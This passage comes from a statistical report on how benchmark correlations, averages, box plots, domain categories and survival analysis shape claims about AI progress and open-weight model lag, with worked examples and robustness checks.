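The component got its name because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A company's priorities can therefore affect its models' scores in a way that general capability does not explain.

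Epoch describes two possible reasons for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

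Benchmark scores may rise together only because developers are investing in all the skills tested. In that case, the scores would stop rising together if developers stopped investing in some of those skills, and no one extending a trend could predict this from the past correlations.

### Four abilities instead of one

The four-axis version of the ECI from 2026 gives each benchmark a loading on each of four abilities. The weighted sum of a test-taker's abilities goes into an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, starting from the score that guessing would earn. A strong ability can therefore compensate for a weak one. The test-takers include AI models and nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts.

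The data alone were too sparse to determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the fit gave different solutions. The runs converged on one set of abilities only after the researchers added two assumptions: experts had to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and each new model in a family was expected, though not required, to improve on the last.

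| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, because recent models have not taken the tests |

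The four-axis version can thus put the best models above human experts in science and below them on abstract puzzles. It also predicted left-out scores far better than a one-axis version. But some of that improvement probably comes from including people, whose strengths differ from the models' much more than the models' differ from one another. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that four numbers are needed to compare models with one another. The placement of people is also uncertain, because four of the ten runs put the human groups in noticeably different positions on the agentic axis.

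### Agreement at the frontier

Correlations across all models overstate how much benchmarks agree about the best models. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general capability and a benchmark-specific part with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Models compared | Standard deviation of general capability | Correlation between two benchmarks | Agreement on the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
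| Weak and strong | 20 points | 0.8 | 80% |
| Strong only | 5 points | 0.2 | 56% |

The benchmarks are equally good in both rows. They agree less about the strong models because those models differ less in general capability, so the parts of the scores specific to each benchmark matter more.

Epoch warns that its correlations depend on the range of models compared. Its METR results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank the second above the first. Results on Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, cover only models released since December 2024, whose rankings could more easily differ between benchmarks.

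Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, compared all models on several leaderboards with the half that had the highest average scores. Wang used effective dimensionality, which is 1 if all the benchmarks are perfectly correlated and equals the number of benchmarks if they are all uncorrelated. For *n* benchmarks with the same correlation *c* between every pair, it is:

effective dimensionality = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c²)

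The last two columns use this formula to convert Wang's results into a typical correlation.

| Benchmarks | Dimensionality, all models | Dimensionality, stronger half | Correlation, all models | Correlation, stronger half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (6) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Extended leaderboard (12) | 2.1 | 4.8 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| LiveBench (7) | 2.6 | 4.7 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
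| Epoch's data (31) | 7.1 | 5.7 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Agreement between benchmarks is much lower among the stronger half of models on three of the four sets. Part of that drop is an artefact of choosing models by their average score, because a model that is weak on one benchmark must do well on others to be included.

In Epoch's data, effective dimensionality instead falls slightly at the frontier. This is poor evidence that benchmarks agree more there, because the data cover only 49 models and effective dimensionality tends to fall when there are fewer models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) gives a formula for effective dimensionality when scores are random. By that formula, with 31 benchmarks, going from 49 models to 25 would lower it from 19 to 14.

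Sha and Zhao also found a correlation that changed sign depending on which models were included. Across 4,576 models, scores on the mathematics test MATH correlated at about +0.5 with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which explains the positive correlation in the full set.

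Which model ranks first can depend on how the benchmarks are weighted, even when the set has few effective dimensions. Sha and Zhao estimated the effective dimensionality of the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tests at only 1.7, yet random weights changed the top model 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

A benchmark's label is also an unreliable guide to how much independent evidence it adds. Scores on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, from biology to economics, had an effective dimensionality of 1.1. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has 20 categories, which Sha and Zhao reduced to 7 groups. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* grouped 27 benchmarks by which models did well on them, and put chess puzzles with software and office tasks. That result is tentative because many pairs of benchmarks had few models in common, but it suggests that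 analysts should check for overlap in the scores rather than in the labels.

### Why similar rankings can hide different trends

A common factor describes differences between models, so benchmarks that share one can still improve at different rates. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. In a principal component analysis (PCA), all five had nearly the same weight in the first component, which explained 90% of the variance. But scores on MMLU rose by 9 percentage points a year and scores on MATH by 34. PCA on standardised scores cannot show this difference, because standardising gives every benchmark the same spread.

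Krakauer also removed each benchmark's time trend, leaving only how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. The first component still explained 77% of the variance. General improvement over time therefore does not fully explain the common factor, although 19 models are a small sample.

Trends in lag can differ even when benchmarks agree almost perfectly. In a hypothetical case, a leader and a follower each release a model every month for two years. The leader gains 2 points a month on each of two benchmarks, and the follower's scores also rise linearly.

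| | Leader, both tests | Follower, test A | Follower, test B | Lag on A | Lag on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 8 | 16 | 6 months | 2 months |
| After two years | 68 | 64 | 56 | 2 months | 6 months |

The follower is catching up on test A but falling behind on test B. Yet the correlation between the two tests across all 50 models is 0.99, because nearly all the variation comes from scores rising over the two years. So a high correlation between benchmarks is no reason to expect the lag to shrink on all of them.

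Only a perfect rank correlation would rule this out. Even then, progress could speed up on one test and slow down on the other, because rankings don't show how far apart the scores are.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows how much those distances can matter. Zhu estimated how fast the price of AI had fallen at constant quality, measuring quality with a capability scale fitted to 64 benchmarks. Ten older benchmarks, called anchors, linked earlier and later models. Leaving out six anchors that showed signs of possible contamination hardly changed the models' order (rank correlation 0.998).

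But it lowered the estimated annual fall in log price by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of the three methods of handling measurement error. These are large changes, because the estimates across all the versions ranged only from 0.34 to 0.89. Under the third method, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### What dependence costs

Averaging the trends from many benchmarks reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose that *n* benchmarks each give an estimate of the same overall trend, with equally large errors, and that *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two. The average then has the same precision as the average of this many independent benchmarks:

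effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between errors | 5 benchmarks | 18 benchmarks | 100 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 18 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the errors in Dborin's 18 lag trends had a correlation of 0.3, the trends would provide about as much information as 3 independent ones, or about 1.4 if the correlation were 0.7. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number of independent trends can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

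Correlation between benchmarks' errors can determine whether a trend is distinguishable from chance. If 18 benchmarks each estimate the change in lag with a standard error of 3 months and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.7 months, and a change of 2 months would be fairly clear. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the average is 1.7 months, and the same change could easily be due to chance.

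The *r* in this formula measures whether two trend estimates tend to miss the overall trend in the same direction. It differs from the published correlation between scores, which arises mainly because better models do better on all benchmarks and so reflects real information about the models. In the example of tests A and B, scores have a correlation of 0.99, but the lag trends miss their average in opposite directions. Putting Epoch's score correlation of 0.73 into the formula would reduce Dborin's 18 benchmarks to the equivalent of 1.3 independent ones, but Epoch's analysis doesn't support that figure.

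Trend errors can be correlated across benchmarks because the same strong model is missing from many of them, a faulty host lowers an open-weight model's scores on all of them, or developers tune their models to the whole group. Near-duplicates, such as two versions of Terminal-Bench, probably share most of their errors and should count as little more than one benchmark.

Shared errors partly cancel when an analyst compares two benchmarks. If two lag trends each have a standard error of 3 months, their difference has a standard error of 4.2 months when the errors are independent, but 2.3 months when the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Dborin's data could therefore be weak evidence about the average lag and still be good evidence that coding differs from the rest.

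### How benchmarks enter the set

The formula assumes that the benchmarks are right on average, even if their errors are correlated. That assumption may fail because benchmarks aren't a random sample of all the work that AI could do. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues found that a different choice of tasks could change which machine-learning method looked best, which they called a "benchmark lottery".

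Developers now choose many of the benchmarks used to judge AI progress. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. The study left out technical documents, where developers often report more results, so the overlap in all published scores is probably larger.

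Selective reporting can distort even a broad average. Suppose a model's results on 20 benchmarks scatter around its overall level with a standard deviation of 3 points. If its developer publishes only the best five, their average will be about 3.6 points too high. The ECI is less exposed to selective reporting because it also uses independent results.

Index makers also choose benchmarks selectively. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are sensible, but developers have the most reason to train for widely used tests, and unsaturated tests are the ones where scores can still rise. Studies of benchmarks also favor widely used ones. Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 benchmarks and included those from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five reports, so their results may not apply to the many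 benchmarks that only one developer uses.

Tasks that are easy to grade are probably overrepresented. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks in the study by Baack and colleagues include mathematics, although some, such as MMLU, are broad exams with only some mathematics questions. A mathematics answer is usually easy to check against a key, while judging a legal strategy takes an expert's time. Developers also train most on easily graded tasks, so models may improve fastest on the tasks that benchmarks cover best. If that makes progress look 5 points a year faster than it is across all useful work, an average of 100 such benchmarks will still overstate it by 5 points a year.

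Training towards known tests has a similar effect. Zhu checked nine anchors, older tests that connect one generation of models to the next, and found that six were relatively easier or harder for newer models than for older ones of the same estimated capability. Contamination, where a model has seen the test's questions in training, could cause this, but so could a real change in models' strengths. Developers' own results supply 40% of the anchors' scores, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks, so outsiders have less independent evidence for detecting the problem.

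## What do averages, box plots and domain breakdowns show and hide?

Readers need something shorter than 18 charts showing the lag on each benchmark. Every summary leaves something out, and that may be the largest change in the data. In the next example, open-weight models are behind on eight hypothetical benchmarks. Over a year, the lag falls by 13 months on the coding benchmark and grows by one month on each of the other seven.

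| | Coding | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in year 1, months | 15 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Lag in year 2, months | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

### Four averages

Besides the mean, an analyst can use the median, which is the middle lag (or halfway between the middle two). A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. The interquartile mean is a trimmed mean that leaves out a quarter of the values at each end.

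| Average | Year 1 | Year 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 5.25 | What lag should one expect on a benchmark picked at random? |
| Median | 4.5 | 5.0 | What lag separates the shorter half from the longer half? |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 5.2 | 5.0 | What is the mean without the most extreme lags? |
| Interquartile mean | 4.75 | 5.0 | What is the mean lag in the middle half? |

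Two of the averages fall and two rise. The mean falls because of coding. The trimmed mean excludes coding in both years, first as the longest lag and then as the shortest. It falls even though the lag grew on every benchmark it includes, because it replaces H, at 9 months in year 1, with B, at 3 months in year 2.

It is better to calculate the change on each benchmark first and then average the changes. The mean change is −0.75 months, the same as the difference between the two means. The median, trimmed mean and interquartile mean of the changes are all +1 month. Together, these averages show that the lag grew on a typical benchmark but fell so far on one that the mean went down.

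### The Atari case study

Much of the advice on averaging across tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often by playing video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues, studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives a program little time to learn each one. Researchers typically trained an algorithm only a few times per game and published its mean or median score without a margin of error.

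Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each game to see how much a result from a few runs depends on luck. The medians varied enough to make some published comparisons unreliable. For example, the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published score.

The ranking of some algorithms also depended on the summary statistic. A few games with very high scores can dominate the mean, while the median can miss large changes in many games. With 26 games, the median is halfway between the 13th and 14th scores, so an algorithm could drop to zero on its 12 worst games without changing it. As a compromise, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs of all games. With 100 runs per game, that is the middle 1,300 of 2,600 scores.

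This advice is less useful for lags. There is usually only one lag per benchmark at a given date, so the interquartile mean discards whole benchmarks. With Dborin's 18 measures, it would drop the four or five longest lags, probably including the 15-month lag in coding. An extreme score on one Atari game is often a nuisance when comparing algorithms, but the fall in the coding lag was Dborin's most interesting result.

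An easier practice to borrow from this field is averaging the versions of a test before combining it with other tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests programs on modified versions of Atari games, averages the scores across each game's versions first, so that a game with many versions doesn't count more than the others. An analyst could do the same with the three versions of Terminal-Bench.

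### Performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which show the share of scores that reach each threshold. For lags, the profile shows the share of benchmarks on which the follower is at most a given number of months behind. The table lists these shares for the eight benchmarks.

| Lag of at most | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
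| 4 months | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 6 months | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 12 months | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Year 1 looks better at 4 months and year 2 looks better at 12, so the two curves cross, which is why the averages could disagree. If one year's curve were at least as high as the other's at every threshold, none of the four averages could favour the other year. Readers can therefore use the profiles to check whether the choice of average matters. But a profile doesn't identify the benchmarks, so it can't show that coding went from last place to first.

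Language-model evaluations seem to have adopted performance profiles more than the interquartile mean. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on 13 tasks, such as classifying images and predicting house prices. The tasks are scored on different scales, so the profile shows the share of tasks on which a model comes within a given factor of the best one. The area under the profile curve gives a single score. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) adopted the curve and the score from MLGym, and *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) still reports the score.

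These profiles follow a 2002 method by Dolan and Moré for comparing optimisation software, rather than the version that Agarwal and colleagues proposed. They scale scores to the best model, so a stronger new model can lower the other models' curves and distort trends. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem.

*KernelBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write fast code for graphics chips. It measures the share of tasks on which the code is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the reference code, for fixed values of *p*. *AscendGYM* (2026), a similar benchmark for Ascend chips, reports this share next to the geometric mean of the speed-ups. The two measures complement each other because results with the same mean can have different shares. If one of four programs becomes 16 times as fast and the other three stay the same, the geometric mean is 2, the same as if all four had doubled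 in speed. But the share of programs with a speed-up above 1.5 is 25% in the first case and 100% in the second.

### What a row of boxes leaves out

In a box plot, the box covers the middle half of the sorted values, and a line inside it marks the median. In year 1 of the example, the box runs from 3.5 to 7.5 months, and the median is 4.5 months.

Whiskers extend from the box towards the more extreme values. Under the usual rule, each whisker ends at the furthest value within 1.5 box lengths of the box. The box here is 4 months long, so the upper whisker could reach 13.5 months. It stops at H's 9 months, and coding's 15 appears as a separate dot, called an outlier. Some analysts extend the whiskers to the highest and lowest values instead, so the caption should state the rule.

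A box drawn across benchmarks shows how much the lags vary between them, not the margin of error for the average lag. If there were 800 independent benchmarks instead of eight, with lags spread the same way, the box would be about as long, but the standard error of the mean would be a tenth as large. To estimate the uncertainty of an average, an analyst can resample the benchmarks, as *Brittlebench* (2026) does with six.

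A box plot can also suggest a typical value where there is none. Suppose the lag is 4, 5, 5 and 6 months on four public benchmarks and 8, 9, 9 and 10 months on four private ones. The box runs from 5 to 9 months, with the median at 7, but no benchmark has a lag between 6 and 8. Drawing the individual points makes the two groups visible. *SurvICL* (2026), which tests a medical prediction model on many datasets, adds a point for each dataset to its box plots.

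Points are less helpful when a chart shows a row of boxes over time, as Dborin's monthly chart of 18 measures does, because readers can't follow a benchmark from one box to the next. In the table, two different histories for the eight benchmarks produce exactly the same pair of boxes.

| Lag in year 1 | Year 2, first history | Year 2, second history |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (coding) | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
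| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 7 |

In the first history, open-weight models nearly catch up in coding and fall further behind on everything else. In the second, they are still 10 months behind in coding, and the lag grows on only one benchmark. The year-2 lags are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 10 months in both histories, so the averages and performance profiles are identical.

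Adding or removing benchmarks can also shift the boxes in a box plot, just as it can shift an index. Writing the number of benchmarks under each box would show when one was added, but not when one was swapped for another.

A row of monthly boxes also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Until a better open-weight model comes out, each month's lag at least partly repeats the last one, because both depend on the same release. Over two years, 18 benchmarks produce 432 monthly lags, but if open-weight models set a new record on each benchmark every four months, those lags depend on only 108 records. A single release may have set many of those records. A line fitted to the monthly averages can therefore look much more certain than it should.

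The simplest remedy is to draw one thin line per benchmark behind the boxes. Readers can then see which benchmarks moved and when benchmarks joined or left. An unbroken lag is also easy to recognise, because its line rises by exactly one month each month. If there are too many lines to read, an analyst can highlight the few that changed most and leave the rest grey.

### Who decides what counts as reasoning?

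A domain breakdown averages the benchmarks within each subject, such as coding or science, and can reveal opposing trends that an overall average hides. But each average depends on very few benchmarks. The analysis of 17 benchmarks that found longer lags on private tests used four categories, with about four benchmarks in each. Its breakdown left out a test of understanding long stories, which didn't fit any category.

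The analyst also chooses the categories, and reasonable people put the same test in different ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, and *Benchmark^2* (2026), a study of benchmark quality, share several tests.

| Test | Content | Category in the Llama 3 report | Category in *Benchmark^2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Arithmetic and counting based on a passage of text | Maths, reasoning and problem solving | General reasoning |
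| ARC | School science questions (unrelated to ARC-AGI) | Maths, reasoning and problem solving | General reasoning |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A mixture of difficult tasks | Aggregate | General reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions | Aggregate | Knowledge and understanding |

Both schemes are defensible. DROP could just as well go under reading comprehension, a category the Llama 3 report has but doesn't use for DROP. Someone who reads that a model improved at "reasoning" therefore needs to know which tests the word covers.

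Moving a single benchmark from one category to another can change the conclusion. In one example, the lag grows by 1 month on each of two science tests and falls by 7 and 5 months on two coding tests. It falls by 3 months on a fifth test, which could count as either science or coding because it asks models to write programs for scientific research.

| | Mean change in science | Mean change in coding |
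|---|---|---|
| Scientific programming filed under coding | +1 month | −5 months |
| Scientific programming filed under science | −0.3 months | −6 months |

Open-weight models are falling behind in science in the first row and catching up slightly in the second. Moving the test makes their progress look better in both domains, even though no lag has changed, because the test's 3-month fall in lag is worse than the coding average but better than the science average. The mean of the five tests is −2.6 months in both rows, but an average that weights the two domains equally goes from −2 to −3.2 months.

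Publishing the categories before calculating any results would stop an analyst from choosing categories to suit the results. Listing each test's change under its domain is even more useful, because readers can then regroup the tests themselves. When a domain has only two or three tests, the list takes up hardly more space than the average.

### Lags that have not ended

All these summaries need a number for every lag, but some lags are still running. Suppose that closed models have reached five score levels. Open-weight models matched three of them after 4, 5 and 6 months, and still haven't matched the other two after 9 and 12 months. The mean of the finished lags is 5 months, which is too low for the whole group. The two unfinished lags will last at least 9 and 12 months, so the true mean is at least:

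(4 + 5 + 6 + 9 + 12) / 5 = 7.2 months

The median, by contrast, is already known to be 6 months. Three lags lasted 6 months or less and the other two have already lasted longer, so their final lengths won't change the median.

This problem affects forward-looking lags but not backward-looking ones. For example, in Bulatov's June snapshot, open-weight models had not yet matched any index score from 52 to 60.

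Survival analysis is the standard method for data of this kind. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They call these patients' survival times censored, meaning that they know only that the times are longer than those observed. *Too much information*, a study of programs that solve logical formulas, applied the method to runs that the researchers had to stop before the program found a solution.

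The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the usual starting point. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, each patient counts for as long as researchers know that the event hasn't happened. For lags, the event is an open-weight model matching the score:

share still unmatched after t months = product of (1 − newly matched / still waiting), over every lag length up to t at which a match occurred

The next table adds a sixth score level to the example. Closed models reached it 4.5 months ago, and open-weight models haven't reached it yet.

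| Lag, months | Levels still waiting just before | Newly matched | Share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 62% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 62% × 2/3 = 42% |

The newest level counts in the first row because its lag has already passed 4 months, but not in the second because nobody knows yet whether the lag will reach 5. This lets the estimate include a lag that is still running without treating it as a short one.

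*Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* (Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha, 2020) defines median survival as the time by which half of the participants have had the event. The share still unmatched first falls below half at 6 months, so the median lag is 6 months. The mean can't be estimated without further assumptions, because the curve stops at 42% unmatched and the data don't show how long the remaining lags will last.

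*Nonparametric estimation of median survival times* assumes that when observation stops is unrelated to how long the event takes, and lags can easily break this assumption. The most recent lags always have the least time to finish. If open-weight developers have become slower, these lags will also be the longest, and the estimate will depend too much on older, shorter ones. Separate curves for levels that closed models reached in different years would help reveal this.

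Kaplan–Meier estimates also assume that events happen independently. Lags often end together, as when DeepSeek R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks at once, so the usual margins of error will be too narrow. Another problem arises if a benchmark's owner stops testing open-weight models because they do badly, since the lags then look unfinished for a reason related to their length.

### Choosing a display

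The table matches common questions to the displays that answer them best.

| Question | Display | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the lag on average across the set? | Mean | Whether one benchmark dominates |
| How long is the lag on a typical benchmark? | Median, or interquartile mean if there are many benchmarks | Large changes at the extremes |
| Did the lag grow on most benchmarks? | Change on each benchmark, with the median change | How long the lags were to begin with |
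| On how many benchmarks is the lag under six months? | Performance profile | Which benchmarks they are |
| How much do the benchmarks disagree today? | Box plot with a point for each benchmark | How each lag has changed |
| Which benchmark moved, and when? | One line per benchmark, with boxes in front | Detail, if there are too many lines |
| Do trends differ between subjects? | Domain breakdown that lists the tests | The effect of the choice of categories |
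| How long will it take to match a new score? | Kaplan–Meier curve that includes unfinished lags | Differences between older and newer lags |

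## How can a trend claim be tested against the choice of benchmarks?

Even a well-chosen display shows the trend for only one set of benchmarks, one set of weights and one pair of dates. An analyst can find out whether the trend depends on those choices in five steps:

1. State the claim and the dates it covers.
2. Fix the benchmark set.
3. Estimate the trend on each benchmark separately.
4. Combine the trends by a rule chosen in advance.
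5. Change the choices, first one at a time and then together, and see whether the claim still holds.

Choosing the dates and benchmarks before seeing the results matters because an analyst who has seen the results may pick ones that favor their preferred conclusion, even without meaning to.

### Stating the claim and its dates

"Open-weight models are catching up" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the backward-looking lag, averaged across 12 named benchmarks with equal weights, fell between January 2025 and June 2026. The analyst should also say whether the claim covers the size of the trend or only its direction, because the direction often stays the same in checks where the size changes.

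Zhu's estimates of how fast AI prices fell at constant quality show how much the dates can matter.

| Period | Annual fall in price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 10% to 59% |
| February 2025 to July 2026 | 35% | 6% to 54% |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 52% | 27% to 67% |

The price falls in every row, but moving one end of the period by a month changes the rate of decline considerably. The whole fall happened in 2025. From January to July 2026 the index rose very slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The data therefore support the claim that prices have fallen since January 2025, but not that they are still falling.

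Zhu ended the main period in July after looking at August's result, overriding an earlier rule. Zhu had good reason to do this, because August's prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The 203 models with prices in both months had a median change of zero, so the apparent drop mostly reflected the new source. Readers can judge the decision because Zhu reports the results both ways.

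### Fixing the benchmark set

A written rule for including benchmarks makes it harder to drop one because its results are unwelcome. Zhu required each anchor, a benchmark used to link earlier and later models, to have at least ten scores before 1 July 2024 and at least ten after. The later scores also had to vary enough to show that the benchmark still separated recent models.

A stricter version of the rule barely changed the estimated fall in price, from 39% a year to 38%. But leaving out the six possibly contaminated anchors reduced it from 40% to 29%, even under the method least affected by this change. Removing the benchmarks that a critic would object to is therefore a more useful test than slightly adjusting a threshold.

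The analyst then estimates a trend on each benchmark over the same dates. A benchmark with results for only part of the period can't show the full change, so the analyst should leave it out or use a model that allows for missing dates.

### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

The earlier example of four benchmarks shows how the remaining checks work. Over the period, the lag fell by 13 months in coding and grew by 4 months on each of the other three. With equal weights, the average change is:

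(−13 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = −0.25 months

Leave-one-out analysis repeats the calculation with a different benchmark removed each time. Removing coding makes the average change +4 months. Removing any one of the other benchmarks instead makes it (−13 + 4 + 4) / 3, or about −1.7 months. The claim that the lag fell on average therefore holds only if coding is included.

It is better to change the claim than to exclude coding, which isn't necessarily wrong. The analyst can say that the lag fell by 13 months in coding and grew by 4 months on the other three benchmarks, a claim that holds for any choice of weights.

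Leave-one-out analysis can miss the problem if the set contains near-duplicates. For example, if the analyst adds a second coding benchmark on which the lag also fell by 13 months, removing either coding benchmark still leaves the other in the set.

| Benchmarks left out | Average change in lag, months |
|---|---|
| None | −2.8 |
| Either coding benchmark | −0.25 |
| Any one of the other three | −4.5 |
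| Both coding benchmarks | +4 |

The average is now negative whichever single benchmark the analyst leaves out, so the claim passes the test even though it depends entirely on the coding benchmarks. The analyst should therefore also leave out whole groups at a time, such as all the coding benchmarks, all the public ones, or all those whose scores come from developers.

A trend can also depend on which models are included. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied how 20 language models choose between tasks and found that more capable models tended to have a stronger aversion to long, tedious ones. Since models from the same company may share habits, the researchers repeated the analysis, leaving out one model family at a time. The correlation was weakest without Google's Gemini models, at 0.49. That is still a clear trend, but only just significant at the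 usual 5% level.

### Varying the weights

Instead of removing coding altogether, an analyst can give it more or less weight. If coding has weight *w* and the other three benchmarks share the rest, the average change is:

−13w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 17w

The average change is negative only if *w*, the weight on coding, is above 4/17, or about 24%. Equal weights give coding 25%, so lowering its weight by two percentage points would reverse the conclusion. If reasonable weights for coding range from 10% to 40%, the average change ranges from +2.3 to −2.8 months.

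Reporting the weight at which the conclusion changes is often more useful than reporting the average, because readers can then apply the weights they think are right. For example, they can see that the lag grew if coding gets a tenth of the weight but fell if coding gets half.

The standard guide to such problems is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008 for indices that rank countries on things like competitiveness or the environment. It treats all weights as value judgements, even equal weights, which can look like a way to avoid choosing. It recommends using uncertainty analysis to estimate how far the result could move if all the doubtful choices varied, and sensitivity analysis to identify which of those choices causes most of the movement.

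One way to carry out the first check is to draw many sets of weights at random. If every possible set of weights for the four benchmarks is equally likely, coding gets more than 4/17 of the weight with this probability:

(1 − 4/17)³ = (13/17)³ ≈ 45%

The average lag therefore grows under 55% of the possible weightings, although it falls under equal weights. The 55% is a share of the possible weightings, not the probability that open-weight models fell behind. Nobody would defend many of these weightings, such as those that give 90% of the weight to a single benchmark. A narrower range that the analyst can justify is more informative.

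The handbook also recommends varying other choices along with the weights, such as which indicators to include and how to rescale them. Two changes that don't reverse the result individually can reverse it when combined, as leaving out both coding benchmarks did.

### Resampling questions and benchmarks

A trend's margin of error depends on which step of the study the analyst imagines repeating. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger pool its makers could have used, so the standard error shows how much a score might have differed with other questions of the same kind.

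Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose both score about 80% on the same 200 questions, which gives each score a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the analyst treats the scores as unrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of 4 points. But models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their question-level results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is only 2.8 points.

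For a trend in lag, the analyst can draw a new set of questions for each benchmark at random from its existing ones, allowing repeats, then rescore every model, find the new frontiers and recalculate the lags. Repeating this many times gives an interval for the change in lag. If the change on each of the four benchmarks has a standard error of 1 month, and the errors are independent, the average change has a standard error of half a month and a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.7 months.

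The analyst can also resample the benchmarks, drawing four at random from the original four, again allowing repeats. Some draws will omit coding and others will include it more than once.

| Times coding appears | Chance | Average change in lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | +4 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.25 |
| 2 | 21% | −4.5 |
| 3 | 5% | −8.75 |
| 4 | 0.4% | −13 |

The 95% interval from these draws runs from −8.75 to +4 months, about seven times as wide as the interval from resampling questions. Resampling questions shows how precisely the analyst has measured the average on these four benchmarks, while resampling benchmarks shows how different the average might be on another four of the same general kind.

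The narrower interval is enough for a claim about only the four named benchmarks, but a claim about AI progress in general requires the wider one. Adding more questions to each benchmark would shrink the narrower interval but barely change the wider one, because shrinking that requires more benchmarks.

Four benchmarks are too few for the second interval to be reliable. Resampling also assumes that the benchmarks are independent draws from a wider population, but benchmarks often overlap, and developers and index makers choose them for particular reasons. Even the wider interval is therefore probably too narrow.

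### A multilevel model

With more benchmarks, an analyst can estimate the shared trend and the disagreement together. A multilevel model does this by giving each benchmark its own straight line while assuming that the lines vary around a common one:

y_bt = (A + a_b) + (B + b_b)t + error

Here y_bt is the lag on benchmark *b* at time *t*. *A* is the average lag at the start and *B* is the shared trend, in months of lag per year. The term a_b is how far benchmark *b* starts above or below the average, and b_b is how far its trend differs from the shared one.

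The separate starting levels are useful when benchmarks join at different times. If a new benchmark has a lag of 10 months while the others average 4, a plain monthly average will jump when it joins. In the multilevel model, the new benchmark gets a high starting level, a_b, so the jump doesn't look like a trend. The new benchmark can still change *B* if its lag grows or shrinks at a different rate from the others.

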